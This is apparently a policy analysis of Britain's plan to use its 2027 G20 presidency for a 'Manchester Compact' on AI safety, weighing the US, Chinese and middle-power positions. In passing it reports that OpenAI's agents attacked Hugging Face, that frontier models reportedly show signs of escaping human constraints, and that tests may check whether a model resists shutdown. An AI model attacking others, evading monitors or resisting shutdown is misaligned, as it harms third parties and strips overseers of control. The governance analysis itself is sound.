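Some middle powers make things that American AI companies cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures the chips, South Korea leads in the fast memory that sits beside them, and Japan supplies materials and equipment.

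Britain's best claim here is Arm, a Cambridge company whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone and a growing number of AI servers. But the Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016, just as Google had bought DeepMind. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls DeepMind's sale a major strategic loss and recommends that governments give themselves the power to block such sales. Kendall hoped newer British firms would win 5% of the AI chip market, which would make Britain a useful supplier but not an indispensable one.

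Winter-Levy concludes that controlling a bottleneck would be valuable in almost every future, because the United States would be reluctant to cut off a country whose products it needs. Brookings agrees that the dependence is mutual but warns against using it as a weapon. Washington could respond with tariffs or restrictions on chips and cloud services, and American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology.

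Of these measures, only a threat to stop supplies could directly slow the training of new models. It would also be the hardest to carry out, because the Netherlands or Taiwan would have to risk its most important industry, and in Taiwan's case its security, for a safety agreement that Britain had drafted. Countries with this leverage will probably want to save it to protect their own access.

### Anton Leicht's case against trying

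In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, advises safety campaigners to stop trying to influence American developers from abroad. He thinks the strategy was always doubtful and is now untenable.

Leicht's first reason is that rules that use one market to change a company's behaviour worldwide work best when few politicians are watching. Officials can then settle the details, and companies can build their systems around them, before anyone objects. He thinks Europe's data protection law may have succeeded this way. AI now has the full attention of governments, and a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the White House to intervene. Leicht also doubts that Europe's transparency rules add enough to what California already requires to have been worth the effort.

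Leicht believes the attempt is harmful as well as ineffective. He argues that it lets American politicians dismiss safety as a European import, and that campaigners in middle powers lose credibility when they ask a government to use what little bargaining power it has for the whole world's benefit. He wants campaigners to help their own countries resist AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and avoid becoming poor as income moves to American companies. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

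This argument is strong against expensive demands, such as a long delay to a release, but weaker against testing, which developers have often welcomed. OpenAI fixed flaws in GPT-5 after British tests, though no British law required it to. American politics has also changed since Leicht wrote the piece in January 2026. Now that Illinois has an audit rule, it would be harder to call a foreign one European.

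Leicht writes that middle powers "might once again affect AI development" if they became strong enough. But in a June interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that countries without frontier models will by default bear the risks of AI and receive few of its benefits. He likes the idea of middle powers building a frontier model together but, according to his interviewer, Reed, thinks it probably won't happen.

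### What middle powers have put into law

The survey of twenty jurisdictions partly tests Leicht's argument, because it records what these governments had adopted or proposed by 30 July 2026. It covers four subjects: assessment of severe risks, testing of models, bans on dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting of serious incidents. It found 101 relevant documents, and 16 of the 20 jurisdictions had something on at least three of the subjects. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

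Testing shows the problem most clearly. The survey found 136 provisions on it, six of them binding. Four of those six require somebody to carry out an evaluation, and two apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's 2025 framework law. (The survey's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU places such a duty on developers, which seems to overlook its own finding about South Korea.)

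The non-binding provisions are often vague. Most name a type of test without giving a pass mark, and 90 of the 136 let organisations assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The British institute has no statutory mandate.

A group that wanted common rules would also have to agree on what the rules should prevent. New South Wales asks whether a system has an emergency stop and limits on copying itself. India wants a person to approve critical actions. The Emirates' ethics principles say AI should not hurt or deceive people on its own initiative, and the EU's code tells developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. All four concern losing control of AI, but a developer could satisfy one while failing another.

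The survey counts sections of text, so a long guidance document can outweigh a short law with large fines. Its categories come partly from EU legislation, which helps the EU score well. It also leaves out defence. The sample was not random, so the percentages describe only these twenty jurisdictions.

Even so, the findings fit Leicht's description of middle powers better than Kendall's hopes for them. They do not prove Leicht's claim that binding rules would fail, because hardly anyone has tried such rules. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would place duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July. The survey concludes that middle powers can't by themselves write treaties to restrain frontier companies, but can build the testing and reporting systems that a treaty would need, starting in their own countries.

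### Pax Silica and other groups led by superpowers

Many of the countries that Britain would want to recruit have already joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. Britain signed early. By September 2026 the initiative had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in June after initial opposition from France.

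In August Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to 35 governments that had signed a related American statement. According to Brookings, the letter said that joining Pax Silica was a commitment, and that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was probably the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both groups. But the letter did not mention China, and its wording could cover a group led by Britain.

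The letter was an undated draft, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it, but it is still useful evidence of how some American officials think. They might well tolerate a club that compared test results, since the United States already belongs to one, but one that bought chips together and set conditions for American companies would look much more like a duplicate.

### Who else could lead

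Canada is another candidate to lead such a group. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, made the case for cooperation among middle powers at Davos in January 2026, three months before Kendall's speech, and received a standing ovation. He recommended different coalitions for different issues, advice that Hague (2026) quotes with approval. Quencez, in *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, reports that middle-power cooperation appeals to parties across the European political spectrum. Canada has leading researchers, including Bengio, but a Canadian expert told the survey's researchers that the country's voluntary AI code carries little weight because the major developers have not signed it. The University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* proposes that the two countries lead together.

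The EU has the strongest claim to lead on rules. It has the largest market in the group, binding law on all four of the survey's subjects and an office that can fine developers. Its weakness is that its members compete with one another for money and data centres. France has its own AI company, Mistral, and hosted the Paris summit whose statement Britain refused to sign. But Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for finance and customers.

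Brookings proposes a coalition built around Japan and South Korea, with Europe providing capital and customers. Japan's new Noetra project has 44 investors and is developing models for robots and factories, though it plans to run them on about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. South Korea has a binding AI law and, by its government's count, produced eight notable models in 2025.

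Britain has the strongest testing institute and probably the most experience of organising AI diplomacy. Other members might be happy to let it run the technical work while they followed the EU on law and Japan or South Korea on industry. According to Chatham House's February paper, small groups coordinate more easily than large ones but need trust and some way to enforce discipline. Britain would have to earn some of that trust because it left the EU in 2020 and sided with the United States at the Paris AI summit.

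### Whether the group could change how frontier AI is built

The group could change how its members use AI. Hospitals could refuse to use models that fail a shared test, and governments could prepare together for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. These measures wouldn't need US approval, and they would protect people even if the developers changed nothing.

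The group would have less influence on how companies build models. British testers could find flaws for developers to fix, and the EU could require safeguards that cost companies too little to be worth fighting. If more countries joined, companies would be willing to spend more on safeguards before leaving the group's market. These measures would change frontier models, but only late in development, and only if a company wanted to sell the models in member countries. They would not affect systems that a developer keeps for its own research.

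The June cut-off exposed another weakness. Customers can set conditions of sale because a company wants their business, but they lose that leverage when the company's own government forbids the sale. Winter-Levy expects more American restrictions if progress is fast and the best models stay well ahead of cheap alternatives. That gap was not large in 2026, so members that lost access could still get by with open-weight models, though they would have no say over the newest models.

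A group of middle powers would need the United States and China to limit the training of dangerous models. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead through its G20 presidency but must have both countries on board. A middle-power group could still help with the Manchester Compact if its members agreed on tests beforehand, because the two countries would then have a single detailed proposal from a dozen governments to consider.

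## The plan for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027

Burnham intends to put a proposal to the United States and China himself. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and he wants to end the year with the Manchester Compact, an agreement on AI safety that both countries can accept. He has few ways to reward or punish either, so the plan depends heavily on Britain being what he calls an "honest broker".

### Whether a close ally can be an honest broker

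An honest broker helps parties that distrust one another reach an agreement. The broker passes on offers accurately, suggests compromises, and does not use the position to benefit itself or an ally.

A country can broker an agreement even if it is allied with one side. The United States was Israel's closest ally when it brokered the 1978 Camp David accords between Israel and Egypt. Egypt had good reason to accept this, because no other government had much chance of getting concessions out of Israel. China might likewise welcome a British broker if it thought Britain could persuade the United States to change its position, but there is little evidence that Britain can. Although Narayan recovered British testers' access to American models in October 2026, the United States gave up very little by restoring it. The United States could also offer both sides money and weapons at Camp David, and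 Britain has nothing comparable to offer the United States or China.

Burnham made his claim in September, just before his first speech to the UN General Assembly. Stanciuc reports that he called Britain "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI" because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China, and said the AI Security Institute's expertise would help. *Burnham*, in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reports that in the speech he called Britain America's closest ally. He then listed its ties with the EU, China, India and Brazil, its seat on the UN Security Council, and its membership of the Commonwealth and a Pacific trade pact.

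Britain's main advantages in seeking a G20 agreement are its AI testing institute and the G20 chair, which it holds for only a year. Calling it uniquely placed overstates its position, because France also has a permanent seat on the Security Council, belongs to the EU, and got China to sign an AI summit statement that Britain refused to sign.

Burnham's list also points to the main objection to his plan, which is that Britain may be too close to the United States to mediate. *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US* (Carter, 2026) describes a speech that presented Britain as a possible bridge between countries and promoted an AI alliance with the United States. Britain has also joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, and belongs to the G7. According to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, the G7 leaders all want to stop China from winning the race in AI and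 quantum computing. If Burnham shares that aim, he has taken a side in the contest he is offering to mediate.

Britain also wants better access to advanced AI for itself. In July the Carnegie Endowment observed that nobody knew whether, or on what terms, Britain would have access to the most advanced American and Chinese AI. Burnham told the UN that common principles should secure the transparency and access that countries need to prepare, according to *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T. That same month Anthropic was withholding a new model from British testers. Other governments would benefit from better access too, but as a broker asking one of the parties for a favour, Britain has to be careful not to annoy that party.

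These problems matter more on some subjects than on others. Britain would be a poor broker on chip exports because it has sided with Washington. It has a better chance on loss of control, because the US and China are each in danger from their own models as well as the other's. If British officials design a test for whether a model resists being switched off, Chinese researchers can run it on Chinese models and see whether it works, without having to trust anyone's motives.

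### What Burnham announced in November

Barker reports that on 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". A cyberattack had recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and the government suspected the attackers had used AI tools.

Two days earlier he had telephoned Amodei at Anthropic and Hassabis at Google DeepMind. The Prime Minister's Office said he asked them what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do. He planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. The announcement mentions no call to a Chinese developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that in June both companies had asked for a coalition led by the US, which is rather different from having Britain act as broker.

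Burnham also created, and will chair, a Cabinet committee on AI. It is supposed to pursue AI's benefits as well as manage its dangers, so ministers who want data centres and those who want safeguards will have to settle their disagreements in front of him.

He then set out four "guardrails" for the Manchester Compact and said the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December. This left other governments a few weeks at most to study the standards, so the leaders can hardly do more in Miami than start the discussion.

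A standard is much more specific than a guardrail. "People must be able to step in when AI goes wrong" is a guardrail. A standard, to take an invented example, might require a developer to be able to stop every running copy of a model within five minutes, and to prove it once a month to an outside engineer. Almost any government could sign the guardrail, but a company would have to do work to meet the standard.

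### What the four guardrails would require

**Human control.** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene. Developers would have to monitor the models they use internally, including those that help build their successors. According to the institute's letter to Burnham, people at Anthropic had read only about one in 2,000 of the records that automated monitors flagged. Under a literal requirement for human control, developers would need far more reviewers, slower agents, or better reasons to trust the monitors.

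Burnham's principle is that humans must "always retain control", but he has not explained what counts as control. It could mean that a person must approve each important step in training a new model, or only that somebody could switch the system off. The first rule would slow the leading developers considerably, while most of them would claim to meet the second already. A government that signed would have to choose between these rules and decide whether a company may let AI run its research at all.

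**Openness about risks and incidents.** Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. California and New York already have legal deadlines for reporting incidents. The compact would add most in countries without such a rule, such as Britain. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but this covers operators hit by an AI-assisted attack, not the developer of the AI.

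Governments would need an office to receive the reports and an agreement on sharing them. It isn't clear whether a Chinese company would report to anyone except the Chinese government, or whether the US government would share a report about a flaw that hackers could still exploit. A developer also can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI learned about its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, so a reporting deadline is of little use without the monitoring that the first guardrail requires.

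**Independent checks.** Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. A company would have to give them access to its models, and a government would have to let them in. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain can't demand such access even at home.

China is very unlikely to let foreigners examine its companies' model weights, as Wilkinson and colleagues argue, and the United States would probably refuse too. Instead, each government could check its own companies by a shared method, and the others could accept the results. Aviation regulators have long done something similar. The weakness of their system became obvious in March 2019, when a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed and China and the EU grounded the aircraft, which the American regulator had approved and was still defending. They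 could reject the American assessment because they had their own engineers. Most governments have nobody who could challenge an American or Chinese test of a frontier model, and the British institute could help them most by providing that expertise.

The guardrail leaves open who counts as independent, whether checks happen during development or only before release, and what follows from a bad result.

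**Public confidence and misuse.** Under the plan, the public should be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine, and kept from "bad actors". No company can comply with a requirement that people feel confident, but keeping models away from criminals is a more concrete goal. Developers who sell access can check who their customers are and block dangerous requests, but developers who publish a model's weights can't take them back.

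Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this guardrail might affect Chinese companies most, while checks on the most advanced models would fall mainly on American ones. A bargain might be possible because each side would be giving something up. But the agreement would need a definition of "bad actor", and some G20 members would be tempted to include journalists in it.

The guardrails add little as statements of principle. In Osaka in 2019, G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi Jinping, welcomed a set of non-binding AI principles that already included transparency, safety, accountability and safeguards for human decision-making. Almost everything new in the Manchester Compact would have to come from the institute's standards.

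### What the chair of the G20 can do

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It has no permanent staff and cannot compel a member to do anything. A different country chairs it each year. The chair chooses the themes, invites guests, hosts meetings of ministers and officials, and circulates the drafts. Officials negotiate a text until nobody objects, without a vote, so any government can hold up a sentence.

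The chair still has considerable influence, as the past year shows. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes how leaders meeting in Johannesburg in November 2025 treated AI mainly as a means of inclusive and sustainable development. The United States took no part, and the article warned that the country risked being left out. The United States then took the chair, and within ten months every member had agreed to a statement about promoting innovation.

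Britain can change the G20's agenda again in 2027. The summit will take place in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The next chair can then change the agenda back, but Burnham is lucky that South Korea is due to take over in 2028, because South Korea co-hosted the Seoul AI summit with Britain and has a binding AI law. Leaders could agree in Manchester to give governments and companies a year to act, and to ask South Korea to report on the results.

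Turobov (2025), writing for the Bennett School at Cambridge, is more hopeful about the G20 than most. He analysed 71 of its official documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024, and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. He concludes that the group has quietly built cooperation that great-power rivalry has not disturbed.

The finding is weak evidence about what the members want, because they write these documents by consensus and leave out any phrase that accuses or alarms one of them. The study also ends before Trump's return to office, and the wording has shifted a little since. In September 2026 ministers said they wanted their technology policies to "strengthen national competitiveness". Turobov does show that the G20 habitually discusses AI without quarrelling, which a chair can use.

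When consensus fails, the chair can weaken the text until everyone accepts it, or record the disagreement, as happened with a statement from the G20's finance ministers in September 2026. China agreed to only part of that statement, objecting to passages on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). In Hamburg in 2017, 19 members reaffirmed the Paris climate agreement in a declaration that also noted Trump's decision to leave it. Manchester could produce a similar declaration on AI, with one member dissenting.

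A non-binding G20 text can still be useful because governments cite the G20's wording when they act at home (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). A British or Brazilian minister proposing a law on incident reports could say that every large economy had agreed to the idea. Governments can also cite wording against regulation, which is why Washington worked hard on the text in September.

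### Washington's position

Stan reports that on 1 September a White House official said the United States would urge G20 members not to set up new institutions to govern AI. The occasion was a two-day meeting of ministers in North Carolina, hosted by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser. Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended, and Musk joined by video. Canada had said it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

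That week the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created at Brown's London summit, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyberattacks were the most immediate threat to financial stability. At the same time, the G20's chair was arguing against creating another such body.

The US government got most of what it wanted. In their statement, G20 ministers (2026) called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, while allowing for international discussions. They affirmed that consumers would decide which AI models suited them best "through free market competition". They did not mention loss of control, frontier models or incident reporting. They also launched an "AI Prosperity Compact", which is about training workers and is unrelated to Burnham's compact.

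The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) confirms that Britain agreed to all this. Less than three weeks later, Burnham promised the UN a common set of global principles. British negotiators can expect the Americans to remind them of the earlier agreement.

TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) goes too far, though, in describing the agreed principles as favouring rules on demonstrated harms over hypothetical risks. Huang asked for that, but in the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers said they would use existing regulators where appropriate and aim new rules at problems that existing law can't handle. An AI system that escapes its developer's control seems to be that kind of problem. Ministers also didn't explicitly rule out new bodies.

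The September texts also leave Britain some room on standards. Ministers supported international standards that specify a result and let companies choose how to achieve it. They also encouraged members to advance "measurement science for AI", a phrase close to the name of the international network of testing institutes that Britain coordinates. A proposal for shared tests run by existing institutes would fit wording the United States wrote.

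Trump's own statements since then have been less encouraging. He has acknowledged some risks of AI, but Stanciuc reports that he called warnings about threats to humanity's existence a "HOAX". On 22 September, Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN. Burnham met him the same day, and had said beforehand that he would assure the president Britain was taking a measured approach.

A week later Trump signed his accord with six companies, whose promises resemble Burnham's first and third guardrails. The administration seems to object less to checks on frontier developers than to anyone else running those checks. Vance made a similar objection at the Paris summit in 2025, when he said the world needed "international regulatory regimes that foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it", according to Computer Weekly. British officials may therefore do better by asking other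 countries to adopt an improved version of the American arrangement than by asking Trump to join a British one.

The Miami summit will show whether the White House has changed its position. If the leaders repeat the sentence on national sovereignty and say nothing about loss of control, Britain will take over the chair with the most recent G20 agreement at odds with its plan. If they ask officials to study the institute's standards, Burnham will have a mandate to work from. Britain cannot wait for a friendlier president, because Trump's term runs until January 2029.

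Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on Google DeepMind, thinks that AI urgently needs regulation but that Europe will have to follow the American lead, according to Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026). If he is right, Burnham's most important negotiation is with the US government, and the other G20 members will mostly decide whether to accept the result.

### Beijing's position

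China has backed the G20's work while building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It has its headquarters in China, and the United States is not a member. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two powers as moving further apart at that summer's meetings.

Yet in September China agreed to the American-led principles in North Carolina. TechRepublic calls this tactical and argues that both powers gain from weak international rules, because each wants to protect its companies' place in the market. That is plausible, but the article quotes no Chinese official. A simpler explanation is that the principles call for every government to make its own policy, which suits Beijing.

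China has become more interested in the subject of Burnham's compact. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on these risks to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

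The essay allows Chinese officials to discuss loss of control without departing from the party's line. It is not a negotiating position, though, and the party could conclude from it that the world needs China's organisation more than Britain's compact. On paper, the party's leaders now sound closer to Burnham on loss of control than Trump does. This could be awkward for London, because if China accepts the guardrails first, some people in Washington will take that as a reason to reject them.

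China could easily agree that humans should keep control of AI, since the Communist Party wants to stay in control itself. It would find it much harder to accept outside checks on Chinese companies and limits on open-weight releases, which are the commitments that would reassure an American negotiator.

### Competing plans and divided ministers

The day before Burnham's UN speech, Norway and Finland launched their own initiative for international control of AI. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that more than 20 countries had joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Neither Norway nor Finland has its own seat in the G20, so they may welcome a chair who can raise their ideas there. But their initiative could also produce a stronger text than Burnham's, which would give the countries that care most about safety less reason to spend 2027 negotiating a weak one.

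Chan and Alden, of the foreign policy think tank LSE IDEAS, identify two risks for global rules on AI. One is fragmentation, in which groups led by the G7 and by China set competing standards. The other is hollowness, in which new international arrangements do very little. A host who tries hard to avoid fragmentation can easily cause hollowness, because the surest way to keep every country involved is to ask for nothing difficult.

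Politico's analysis of the plan, published in the first week of December, also lists the British government as an obstacle. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on the analysis, says that London has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements among its own ministers on a very tight timetable. Britain's first task will be to win agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI.

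Burnham came to the subject late. According to Enikos, he admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister, and said the importance of the issue had changed beyond belief during his four months in office. Some of his more technically minded colleagues were scornful about this on WhatsApp. There is no shame in changing one's mind about AI in 2026, but other governments may wonder how settled his new opinion is. Barker suggests, based on those four months, that Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically.

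In October Breese found the government still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Until it agrees, British officials will be asking other countries to fill in details that their own ministers have not settled. The new Cabinet committee could settle these questions fairly quickly, and probably has to by the spring for the standards to get through a year of meetings.

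The headline on the Greek report calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which is different from an honest broker. A coalition of the willing goes ahead without governments that refuse to join, as Canada did on landmines. Krasodomski thinks the compact needs both the United States and China, which makes it more like the test ban. Britain will probably have to choose between these methods in 2027. Threatening to proceed without the United States might help to bring it in, but Britain has avoided such threats for years, and the threat is weak when most of the frontier AI companies are American.

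### What would count as success

The compact would succeed if the United States and China both signed it and developers in both countries then did something they had not already promised to do. It would not need to be a treaty or create a new body. Members could agree that developers would report any serious loss of control to their own government within 72 hours, and that governments would share the essentials with one another. They could also agree that an outside tester would examine the most capable models before companies used them heavily internally, and ask the existing network of institutes to publish the results before the 2028 summit. If those tests had led both an American and a Chinese company to change or delay a model by then, Burnham's government would have achieved more on AI than any previous British government.

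Several lesser results would still be worth having. All the members might sign the guardrails and adopt a voluntary testing method, with no deadline. That would repeat the result of the Seoul summit with more governments, including China this time. Or most members might adopt stronger commitments while the United States noted its objections, as it did on climate in Hamburg. The EU, Japan, South Korea and others could then make those commitments conditions of sale, though American developers could ignore them in their own laboratories. An agreement without China would cover more of the frontier companies than one without the United States, but those companies would complain, with some justification, that it restricted them and not their nearest rivals.

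The United States and China could reach their own deal outside the G20 and use British tests to check it. Britain might find this hard to celebrate, because it would have no part in the negotiations and get little of the credit. Yet Britain's contribution would be intellectual leadership by Young's definition, and the deal might reduce the danger more than a G20 agreement named after Manchester would.

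G20 leaders nearly always agree on something, so the most likely failure is a declaration that humans should remain in control of AI, with no standard attached and no deadline for action. A trade dispute or a war could also push AI down the agenda in the final weeks. Either result would be particularly bad for Britain, because Burnham has put international principles ahead of a British law, and the country could reach the end of 2027 with neither a law nor meaningful principles.
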